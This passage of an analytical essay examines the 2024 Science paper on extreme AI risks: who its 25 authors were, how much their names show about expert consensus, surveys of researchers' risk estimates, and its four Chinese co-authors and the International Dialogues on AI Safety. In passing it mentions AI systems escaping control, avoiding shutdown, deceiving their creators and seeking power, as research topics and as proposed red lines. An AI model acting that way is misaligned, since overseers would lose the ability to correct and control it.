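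Xue's two articles appeared in *Chinese Public Administration*, a Chinese-language journal that people drafting an English text in Oxford and Montreal would be unlikely to come across, so Xue or another author in China probably supplied them. Agile governance, in which regulators adjust rules quickly and repeatedly as a technology develops, suits the paper's proposal for requirements that change with AI's capabilities.

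But the references do not prove that the proposal came from Xue. The preprint had already warned against inflexible laws without citing him. He may have contributed that idea in 2023 and added the references later, or the organisers may have written the passage and then asked for literature to support it. The automatic rules may also have come from the preprint's call for companies to make "if-then" commitments, meaning safety measures that a company promises to take if its systems show certain dangerous capabilities. Someone could easily have extended that idea to governments without reading about agile governance.

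Hadfield co-wrote six of the 95 works in the 2024 list, more than most of the group. Bengio and Russell also co-wrote one of her April 2024 papers, on regulating advanced AI agents, so any of the three could have suggested citing it. It is also hard to tell who suggested a reference to the economist Amartya Sen on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Kahneman could plausibly have suggested it, but so could Hadfield, who works on law and economics, or Russell, who writes about how AI systems should weigh human preferences.

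The 2024 reference list includes no work by 13 of the 25 authors, among them Kahneman, Harari, Darrell, Yao and Hinton, whom Oxford's release calls the world's most-cited computer scientist. This does not show that they contributed only their names. An article about policy has little reason to cite Hinton's work on neural networks, and even less to cite Harari's history of humankind or Kahneman's experiments on human judgement. Any of the 13 could have changed the argument by commenting on a draft, without changing the references. The drafts and comments would show who did, but the authors have not made them public.

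## What laureates and non-specialists add to credibility

"Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" lists Hinton, Yao and Kahneman as authors, which gives a reader who knows little about AI a natural but fallible reason to believe its claims. The reader may assume that all three are experts on the question, and that they agree because the evidence supports their view, as is usually the case when experts agree. But a laureate may be an expert on something else, an organiser may have picked people because they agreed, and people who agree may have taken the view from one another.

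Most readers have to judge the people because they cannot judge the subject. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a philosophy article on this difficulty, calls the alternative of assessing the issue for oneself "extremely unpromising", since experts have training that everyone else lacks. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson could sensibly choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

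- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
- how many other experts take each side;
- what other experts think of them, which includes their degrees, posts and prizes;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records, meaning how often they have been right before.

An author list mainly shows how many people endorse a paper and what prizes they have won. The paper also discloses some interests, such as seven authors' ties to companies. Readers can examine its arguments, but most of them rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a layperson cannot check. One example is the claim that AI training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn something by watching one expert rebut another, but a consensus paper includes no opposing expert.

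### What each famous author knows about

Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. He distinguishes this from a reputation for expertise, which can be undeserved. A Turing Award is strong evidence of expertise, but only in the winner's own subject. Bengio and colleagues make claims about at least four subjects: how fast AI will advance, how AI systems could escape control, how companies and governments behave when they compete, and which rules would help.

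Hinton's work on neural networks bears most directly on the paper's claims about the speed of progress, namely that there is no fundamental reason for AI progress to stop at human-level ability, and that AI systems can exchange information faster than people and run as millions of copies. He has spent decades studying how such networks learn, so he is well placed to judge these claims. He can also judge the claims that nobody understands the inner workings of large models and that training data never covers every situation a system will meet. His research gives him no special authority on legal liability or on keeping out state-employed hackers.

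Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. He was right about neural networks, which he worked on for decades while most AI researchers considered them a dead end. But he was too hasty about what they would do to a profession. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals were still training them when the *Science* paper came out. The paper depends on both kinds of judgement, about the technology and about its effects.

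Yao's field, the theory of computation, is further from the paper's main claims. It is most relevant to the discussion of testing, where the paper argues that current tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. Yao made basic contributions to cryptography, where this problem is familiar because a failed attack does not prove that a code is secure. Yao also worked out how two parties can compute a joint answer without showing each other their private data. This might one day help an inspector check a company's system without learning its secrets, although the paper does not propose it. None of this work bears on whether very powerful AI will arrive within two decades.

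Kahneman had no expertise in AI, but several sentences in "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" are about his subject, how people judge probabilities and decide under uncertainty. The paper warns that competition and overconfidence could lead developers to cut corners, and overconfidence was one of his main topics. It also argues that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, which is a judgement about acting under uncertainty that knowledge of neural networks does little to settle.

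Kahneman's research can also count against the paper. He and his colleague Amos Tversky found that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and to think vivid dangers more likely because they come easily to mind. A sceptic could use either finding against a warning of human extinction. In 2009 Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein concluded that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and experts get plenty of feedback on their judgements. Nobody has had feedback on predictions of an AI catastrophe, so by that standard readers should not put much trust in his and his co-authors' intuitions about one.

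Harari trained as a historian of warfare and became famous for books that cover the whole of human history. The paper warns that AI could weaken the "shared understanding of reality" on which society depends, and that companies, governments and armies might voluntarily hand power to AI systems because those that refused would lose to their competitors. A historian can say something useful about both warnings. In the University of Oxford's press release, Harari said that people were fighting among themselves when they should be uniting against a shared threat, which is the sort of thing historians study. He also said that AI might escape our control and endanger our species, a claim for which he has to rely on other people's knowledge.

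The authors who know most about how AI could escape control are less famous than Yao or Kahneman, and a reader who judges by prizes would give them less weight. Krueger has studied systems that learn the wrong goal in training and pursue it competently in new situations. Mindermann co-wrote a paper on why standard deep learning methods might produce such systems. Russell, Dragan and Abbeel co-wrote a 2017 paper on switching AI systems off.

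Nobody on the author list has a track record on the main question, whether humans will lose control of AI. Goldman uses a solar eclipse predicted for 2130 as an example of a prediction that laypeople can eventually check. Almost nobody can work out today whether it is right, but anyone will be able to see on the day. Predictions that humans will lose control of AI can't be checked in time to be useful, and decades without a catastrophe would not refute someone who had put the chance at 5%. Some of the paper's nearer-term claims are easier to check, such as the prediction that companies would build AI systems able to pursue goals on their own.

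### What Oxford's press release got wrong

Oxford called all 25 authors leading AI scientists and said they included "Nobel laureates". In May 2024, when Oxford published this, the only laureate among them was Kahneman, who had won the economics prize in 2002. The plural was wrong until Hinton won the physics prize that October.

The release also called Kahneman "the world's most-cited economist", without naming a ranking. That may be true by some measure, but it depends on the database and on classing a psychologist as an economist. Either way, it is an odd qualification for an article on AI. The release introduced Yao as "China's first Turing Award winner", although he was a professor at Princeton when he won and moved to Tsinghua four years later.

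The most important change in Oxford's press release was that it strengthened the paper's main warning. According to the paper, unchecked AI progress "could culminate" in a large-scale loss of life and the extinction of humanity. Oxford told journalists that there was "a very real chance" of this. The paper gives no probability, and "could" is compatible with a very small one. A journalist who trusted the release because of the names in it would have accepted a stronger claim than those people had signed.

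### Why twenty-five willing names reveal little about the field

The author list hardly helps a reader tell how widely eminent researchers share the paper's view. If 1,000 researchers were eminent enough to be listed, an organiser would have 100 people to approach if 10% of them agreed with the paper, and 600 if 60% did. Either way, the organiser could easily find 25 names, even if half of those approached were too busy or too cautious to sign, and the published list would look much the same.

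A random sample would be far more informative. Suppose that someone drew 25 researchers by lot from a large field and found that exactly 15 agreed. The probability of that result is the number of ways to choose 15 people from 25, which is 3,268,760, multiplied by the chance of any one such combination:

- if 60% of the field agrees, 3,268,760 × 0.6¹⁵ × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.16;
- if 10% of the field agrees, 3,268,760 × 0.1¹⁵ × 0.9¹⁰, or about one in a billion.

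Suppose 25 people were drawn by lot from a field and 15 supported the paper's claims. That result would be about 140 million times more likely if 60% of the field agreed than if 10% did. It would be much better evidence of wide agreement than 25 supporters out of 25 on a list that someone assembled, because everyone who signs a consensus paper is expected to agree with it, whatever the field thinks. Even in a field with 60% support, 25 people drawn at random would all agree only about three times in a million.

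The list shows that at least 25 well-qualified people hold the view, which in the example rules out support below 2.5%. That could matter to a minister who thought only science fiction fans worried about losing control of AI. But hundreds of prominent people had already made that point a year earlier by signing the extinction statement.

A small group chosen without regard to its members' opinions can be more informative than a long list of volunteers. The prize committee chose the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, not their views on risk. Bengio and Hinton signed the *Science* paper, and LeCun takes the opposite view. If 60% of the field's leaders agreed with the paper, the chance that exactly two out of three would agree would be 0.43. If 10% did, it would be 0.027, which is 16 times smaller. This is some evidence that the worry is common among the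 field's leaders. It is weaker than the ratio suggests, because Bengio and Hinton worked closely together for years, and people talk about this trio partly because of the disagreement.

### LeCun's dissent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that LeCun believes the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is "effectively zero", citing a 2023 post in which he put it below 1%. LeCun shares the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so a layperson cannot use the prize to decide which of them to believe.

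Goldman's other tests do not help much either. He thinks that if nothing else separates two experts, it is reasonable to trust the one without a stake in the answer. This favours Hinton a little, because he had left Google when the paper came out, while LeCun worked for Meta, which develops AI. But LeCun had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, long before he joined Meta, so his doubts need not come from his employer.

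To show how quickly developers had extended GPT-4 to browse the web and use other software, the *Science* paper cites four works, including a survey of such methods that LeCun co-wrote. He and the authors evidently agree on some of the facts but disagree about what follows from them. Prizes cannot settle that kind of disagreement, so a layperson who wants to take a side has to evaluate the arguments.

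### Whether the authors judged separately

Even experts who base their opinions on evidence may all rely on the same evidence, or on each other. Goldman uses probability to show why this matters. A listener should ask how much more likely an expert would be to believe a claim if it were true than if it were false. If the expert would believe it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, the ratio is four to one. A listener who first thought the claim 50% likely should then think it 80% likely after learning that the expert believes it.

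If a second expert is equally reliable and judges separately, the two ratios multiply to 16 to one, and the listener should be about 94% confident. If the second expert just repeats the first, the ratio stays at four to one. The same is true if the second expert copies the first only some of the time, as long as the copying is no more likely when the claim is true. Twenty-five separate judgements of this quality would give odds of about a million billion to one. Nobody has, or should have, that much confidence in the *Science* paper, because its authors did not judge separately.

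The computer scientists on the list worked in a few places, with four universities accounting for 16 of the names. More than half had signed the same statement the year before, and they had read many of the same papers. For Goldman, partial independence is enough. A second expert's agreement adds support if that expert could have rejected the claim when the first was wrong, for instance by checking the first one's reasons for faults. Researchers constantly check one another's reasoning, so the computer scientists' agreement counts as more than one opinion, although far fewer than 19.

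Kahneman and Harari probably relied on AI researchers for the technical claims. If so, Goldman's argument implies that their agreement adds little extra weight. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One good reason to doubt the principle here is that people who cannot test a claim still have to decide whom to believe, and some decide better than others. Kahneman could have sided with LeCun. He had spent much of his life studying when experts go wrong, so his choice of Hinton and Bengio adds some weight to their claims, even if he could not have checked their technical reasoning.

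### What surveys of AI researchers found

Surveys are a better guide than any author list to what the field thinks. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey ran in October 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), the same month Bengio and his co-authors released the first version of the *Science* paper. Of these researchers, 1,321 were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

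Brauner co-wrote this survey of nearly 2,800 researchers, but the *Science* paper does not cite it. The paper's abstract says that "many experts" expect rapid, transformative progress, and the survey would have supported that phrase better than 25 signatures could.

A median of 5% is compatible with either side. Someone who gives that answer thinks humanity will probably be fine, but could still want strict rules, since few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. A good part of the field probably agreed with the paper that the danger deserves serious attention. The paper's proposals go much further, and the surveys described here did not include questions about licences or about spending a third of research budgets on safety.

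Field's newer and much smaller survey shows how much the answer depends on the question. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with four statements, and each group's average score on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

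| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

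Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks. An organiser could honestly recruit such a person for either a letter of warning or a letter against alarmism. The safety researchers stand out, but there were at most about ten of them, and most came from the AI safety fellowship that funded Field's work.

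Field also found that people skilled in building AI do not necessarily know about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off, or knew only the name. Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity with the research. The opposite explanation fits equally well, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

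Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted answered, a rate he describes as in line with similar surveys, including the large one from 2023. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply than busy sceptics. The wording of the questions seems a smaller problem for the 2023 survey. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the extinction question, and that all three produced a median of 5% or 10%.

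Other recent estimates are similar when the respondents did not select themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, assuming rapid progress in AI by 2030. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the 2023 question to a Harvard audience before an event on the subject, and the median answer was much higher, in the range from 40 to 60%. The study attributes the gap to several causes, including two years of progress in AI, but the first it names is that the audience had selected itself. People who co-author a consensus paper have also selected themselves or been selected by someone else.

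### How a laureate's name changes readers' verdicts

There is good evidence that a famous name changes how people judge a text, even when they can judge it for themselves. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this using a real finance manuscript, with the help of the journal to which it had been submitted. One of the manuscript's two authors was Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations. The other was Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, who had 42. The editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the manuscript, and the team varied whether they saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

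The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. Of the reviewers who saw only Inoua's name on the manuscript, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. Only 10% of those who saw Inoua's name recommended acceptance or minor changes, compared with 24% who saw no name and 59% who saw Smith's. Smith's name also made reviewers more willing to say that the data supported the conclusions, although both were the same in every copy.

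Smith's name also drew more attention to the manuscript. In a separate part of the experiment, 38.5% of those who replied to an invitation naming Smith agreed to review the manuscript, compared with 28.5% of those who replied to one naming Inoua. Both effects help a four-page article competing for a minister's time.

Huber and colleagues explain the result as a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to things the observer has not examined. These reviewers knew the field and could read the manuscript, so they had less reason to rely on a name than someone who could not read it. Lay readers of the *Science* paper have less knowledge to judge it by, so the names may well influence them more, though the experiment did not test them.

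The study also used a single manuscript at one finance journal, and Smith was a famous economist writing about finance, so it doesn't show whether Kahneman's name would help a paper on AI as much. Other studies of peer review have had mixed results. According to *The present and future of peer review*, reviewers at a computing conference who could see the authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies. But *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts and found that the prestige of the author's country or university made little difference. Personal fame may matter more than affiliation, in which case Hinton, Kahneman and Harari did more for the paper's reception than Berkeley or Oxford did.

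A famous author does not necessarily persuade people who already have opinions on the subject. Field gave each respondent one of four texts at random, including one by Stuart Russell, and asked for their views on AI risk before and after. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but their views barely changed, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. The reviewers of the finance manuscript, by contrast, had no earlier opinion of it to defend.

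The names may also have helped the paper get into *Science*. Even if the journal had hidden them, reviewers could have found the preprint and its author list with a single search. There is no evidence that the names swayed the editors or reviewers, but given the finance experiment, it would be unwise to treat the journal's approval and the authors' fame as independent reasons to believe the paper.

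### The case for a broad list

The organisers had reason to include people from outside machine learning, because much of the paper is about other subjects. Knowing how to train a neural network does not help anyone judge whether companies will obey a licensing law, how a regulator can keep its best staff, or how a court should treat harm that a developer could not predict. Hadfield, Xue, Gao and Acharya have studied such questions, and a list without them would deserve less trust on half of the paper's recommendations. The paper leaves governments to set the thresholds for acceptable risk of catastrophe, which is not a question for experts in any field.

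Outsiders also help counter a bias that specialists share. Goldman warns that a research community may exaggerate its findings to attract money, and that a layperson will have trouble noticing because the whole community does it. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The AI researchers on the list could be suspected of a similar bias, since they stood to gain from the one-third demand. Neither Kahneman nor Harari had an AI laboratory to fund, although Harari published a book about information and AI four months after the article and stood to gain from public interest in the subject.

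The organisers favoured famous outsiders over those whose knowledge the paper needed. The paper borrows the safety case from aviation, medical devices and defence software, points to medicines, finance and nuclear energy as proof that government oversight works, and warns of AI-designed biological weapons. Nobody on the list came from any of those fields. Few newspapers would have named an aviation regulator who had spent a career judging manufacturers' safety cases, but such a person could have explained what goes wrong with them and would have strengthened the paper's central proposal more than Harari did.

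## The four authors from China and what their names signalled

"Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" had four authors from China, and other governments could treat their names as a diplomatic signal. Officials use such public acts to infer what people in another country think or would accept. How much they can infer here depends on who the four were, whether Chinese leaders listen to them, and what the four risked by signing.

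### Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao

Andrew Yao has taught many of the people who build AI in China. He is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and of an older institute there that runs the Yao Class, an undergraduate programme that supplies graduates to some of the country's leading AI start-ups and laboratories. President Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In October 2023, the month the preprint appeared, Yao helped convene a meeting whose participants declared that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades.

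Ya-Qin Zhang came from business. He had been president of Baidu, the Chinese search company that also develops AI, and became the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He had signed the extinction statement that May, so his concern was public before the preprint appeared.

Lan Xue has the closest ties to government. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body for the Ministry of Science and Technology, which in 2021 published ethical norms for AI that included keeping it under human control at all times. At Tsinghua he directs the Institute for AI International Governance and is dean of the Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme where about 80% of students come from outside China.

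Qiqi Gao, a political scientist at the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, was the only one of the four outside Tsinghua. He is not among the signatories from the scientists' meetings that connect the other three to Bengio and Russell, and Singer and colleagues do not profile him among the people behind China's AI safety institute. His name added a university and a discipline to the list, but most of the diplomatic argument depends on the other three.

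### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The meeting that Yao helped to convene was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The other conveners were Zhang, Bengio and Russell, and all four co-wrote the preprint. Specialists call such unofficial meetings track II diplomacy. Participants cannot negotiate for their governments, so they are free to discuss ideas that those governments have not accepted.

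Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, called these events a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI and drew on earlier track II meetings for advice on running them. Their assessment was not independent, since Fynn Heide was the press contact for the first dialogue and signed its statement. He now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series.

The first group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the full statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) on 31 October, a week after the preprint. Six of the 19 signatories also co-wrote the preprint: Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang, Hadfield and Song. The signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund independent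 research in at least the same proportion.

The preprint has the same figure. The two groups had six people in common, so they are unlikely to have arrived at one third separately, though nobody has said which text had it first. The release gives the meeting's date only as "earlier this month", so it may have come before or after the preprint.

The dialogue statement was stricter in places. Its signatories wanted compulsory registration of powerful models, including open-source copies, which anyone can download and modify. If a system crossed a defined red line, its developer would have to shut down every copy immediately.

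The table covers the series up to 2026. It uses the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and, for the London meeting, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Authors from China who took part | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang | A third of AI research budgets for safety; registration of powerful models; shutdown of systems that cross red lines |
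| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang, Xue | No AI that copies or improves itself unaided, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Zhang, Xue | International agreements for AI emergencies; safety guarantees from developers; research on verifying them |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Xue | Red lines that countries can verify; safety testing and monitoring before and after release |
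| London, 2026 | Yao, Zhang | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Yao and Zhang were working with Bengio and Russell through the dialogues when the preprint came out. Xue signed the preprint months before he signed a dialogue statement, so the dialogues do not explain his place on the list. They do not explain Gao's at all.

The Beijing meeting came between the preprint and the *Science* version. The Beijing Academy of AI, a government-backed research centre, helped to host it, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Eight of the 25 *Science* authors signed the resulting statement, among them Hinton. So did the chief executives of two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI and RealAI, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The *Science* paper's supporters were proud that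 it had no industry authors, but the Beijing list was arguably better for diplomacy because it included people whose companies would have to obey the limits.

On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the meeting's organisers. This is the most direct evidence that Chinese officials heard the message, but it comes from the organisers themselves, and officials can express enthusiasm to distinguished guests without planning to act.

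Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to Pugwash, the arms-control conference that began bringing Western and Soviet scientists together in 1957 and won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, hosted the Venice dialogue, so the comparison is partly praise from a partner. Pugwash is a good precedent for scientists keeping in touch while their governments were hostile, but it also shows that such work can take decades, and the *Science* authors did not think the world had that long.

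### The argument from the Chinese names

The diplomatic argument can be set out as three claims and a conclusion:

- senior Chinese scientists also fear extreme AI risks;
- China's leaders listen to those scientists;
- leaders who believe in the danger have reason to accept limits if their rivals accept them too;
- so joint limits are possible, and "China will race anyway" is a weaker reason for Western countries not to regulate.

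In 2023, a LessWrong reader of the preprint "especially liked" the collaboration between Chinese and Western scientists, and was frustrated with people who answered every call for regulation with "but China will get there first!" The reader argued, "There is no arms race unless people decide there's an arms race!", and thought people in the West risked creating the race they feared by insisting that China could not cooperate.

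That goes too far. A race can start without anyone wanting one if each side fears that the other will not stop, and "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" warned that competition could push governments and companies into cutting corners. The reader also noted that China already regulated AI more than the West did, but conceded that fear of extinction might not be the reason. It mostly was not, since according to Singer and colleagues, the Chinese rules of the time dealt mainly with the content that AI systems produced, and safety assessments under the 2023 regulation focused on preventing politically sensitive output. A government can impose such rules and still want the most powerful chatbot in the world.

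### What each audience could learn

The preprint showed Western officials that well-placed people in China were willing to support specific measures, such as licences for the most powerful systems and a possible pause in development. It did not show whether the Chinese government agreed. Better evidence of the government's position came soon, in November 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the declaration proposed no limits, so the four names still provided some evidence of what Chinese experts would accept in practice.

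The names also countered a different suspicion, held by Chinese officials, that Western warnings about AI were a way of holding China back. The LessWrong reader hoped that the Chinese government would now ask its own researchers what they were afraid of, instead of dismissing the subject as "just a crazy Western thing". Singer and colleagues offer some support for this, writing that AI safety gained legitimacy as a policy priority in China partly because senior Chinese figures took part in international forums and publications. Their examples are Bletchley and the extinction statement, and the preprint came from the same period and circle.

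Delegates at the Seoul summit in May 2024 heard similar proposals from several sources. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, argued there for international red lines and listed the March dialogue among the efforts to build on. Some of the scientists in that dialogue had also co-written the *Science* paper, so a delegate who had seen both might have wrongly concluded that two separate groups of Chinese and Western scientists had independently reached similar views.

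### The paper in Chinese

Within a week, Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management published the whole argument in Chinese as *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). In the headline, the school announced that its own Professor Xue had joined a "heavyweight" article in *Science*. The introduction lists the positions that Yao, Zhang and Xue hold at the Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue directs and which supplied the text, but doesn't mention Gao, who is from another university. A Chinese reader would have seen the article as a Tsinghua success as much as a warning.

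The page gives each paragraph in English and then in Chinese. The translators kept several passages that a cautious editor might have cut, including those on human extinction, automated warfare and "pervasive surveillance". They also kept the complaint that existing AI rules leave out the military.

But they softened some of the proposals. The English text says governments must be prepared to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems, while the Chinese says "manage". The English says that regulators "can and should" require developers to give outside auditors thorough access, while the Chinese says only that they can. The Chinese also omits protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of incidents.

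Haste is a more likely explanation than politics. The translators also dropped harmless details, such as the remark that the most powerful systems are trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and anyone who read English could see the original directly above. Still, an official who read only the Chinese would not have learned that the authors wanted licences, the most disputed proposal in the West.

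### Whether the four speak for Chinese scientists

The four names, like the full author list, are poor evidence of what researchers in general believe, and three of the four authors came from one university.

The dialogues also included, among others, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has warned the UN Security Council about extinction, and two chairmen of the Beijing Academy of AI. These people also chose to take part, so their participation shows only that the concern reaches beyond Tsinghua. What Chinese researchers work on is better evidence, because people who spend their working time on a problem presumably think it is real. Singer and colleagues report a noticeable increase by 2023 in Chinese technical research on AI safety, including tests of whether a model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

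Agreement that AI could be dangerous may also hide disagreement about how. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines statements by several leading researchers and finds them broadly reasonable, but sometimes "somewhat fuzzy" in the details. It suggests these views have not faced much hostile debate. To set joint limits, two sides that both fear "loss of control" still have to agree on which systems to restrict.

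They already disagree about open-source models. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs who has signed several dialogue statements, argued in February 2025 that open models have a safety advantage because outsiders can find their faults. She was answering Bengio, who has warned that openly releasing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. The *Science* paper does not discuss open models. Many of the leading ones are Chinese, so a limit on open models would hurt China more than most of the paper's proposals would.

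### Whether Beijing listens to them

The concentration at Tsinghua makes the list weaker evidence of what Chinese scientists think, but it is an advantage for reaching the country's leadership. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are often the main route by which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, and that Tsinghua combines technical prestige with unusually good connections to government. Yao and Xue are less representative than a survey of Chinese laboratories would have been, but at least one of them sits on a government advisory body.

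Closeness to power does not guarantee influence, and it makes the names harder to interpret. University presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, and universities align their research priorities with national aims. A professor in Xue's position is unlikely to sign something the government strongly opposes. His signature therefore suggests that Beijing would tolerate discussion of the proposals, though a government gives up very little by allowing discussion.

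*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the announcement of the Venice dialogue, quotes a claim that many governments, "including China", have used the dialogues' statements as a reference in forming policy. If so, scientists who met unofficially had some effect on policy. But the claim comes from the dialogues' own publicity, and the quotation does not name a Chinese law or document that resulted from them.

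Singer and colleagues are the best-informed specialists on the hopeful side. They conducted dozens of interviews and think a recent speech by Xi suggests these experts may be influencing China's leaders. But they also describe concern about catastrophic risk as a minority position and say policy remains heavily focused on development and competitiveness. Their study is not fully independent of the *Science* paper, because Guest works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Acharya worked when the paper appeared.

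### Cheap talk and China's image

Signing a paper is strong evidence of a scientist's concern only if someone without that concern would have had good reason not to sign. In 2023 and early 2024, a Chinese scientist who signed this paper seems to have given up fairly little. The strictest proposals applied only to the most powerful systems, and American companies were building most of those. Someone who cared nothing about extinction and only wanted China to catch up could have signed happily.

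Two later developments made Yao's position harder to maintain. In July 2024 he said at the opening ceremony of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", so he was now giving his warning inside China as well as abroad. Then, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to shake financial markets worldwide. Chinese leaders began to press for faster AI development, and limits on the most advanced systems would now have affected Chinese firms too. Yao kept giving his warnings anyway, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes him in June 2025 saying that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

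It is hard to say whether any of this hurt Yao personally. Xi's letter of praise also dates from the summer of 2024, so Yao's warnings had evidently not damaged his standing. The letter is good evidence that the leadership respects him, and that respect counts against the idea that speaking up was brave.

Xue took a similar position abroad. In April 2026 he spoke on Capitol Hill at a panel on existential risk chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, alongside David Krueger, another *Science* author. In the transcript in Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue calls the story of an AI race between the United States and China "inaccurate" because a disruptive innovation might put companies from a third country in the lead. That could happen even if American and Chinese companies are racing now.

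He was more convincing about why cooperation had failed. He pointed to uncertain risks that people may not see coming, governments that move more slowly than the technology, and political rivalry between the main AI powers. He told Sanders that existing international efforts were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". When Sanders asked what China was doing about the dangers, Xue gave an answer that a spokesman could have given, saying that its system had weaknesses but supported AI development "in a balanced way". Either a wish to improve China's image or a sincere fear of catastrophe would have given Xue reason to accept the invitation, and he may well have had both.

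### The association of 2025

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a better indication of what the Chinese state wanted from these experts. It launched publicly in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. Yao and Xue are among its leaders. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of AI, and Fu Ying said it had government support. The document presented at the launch included a call for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

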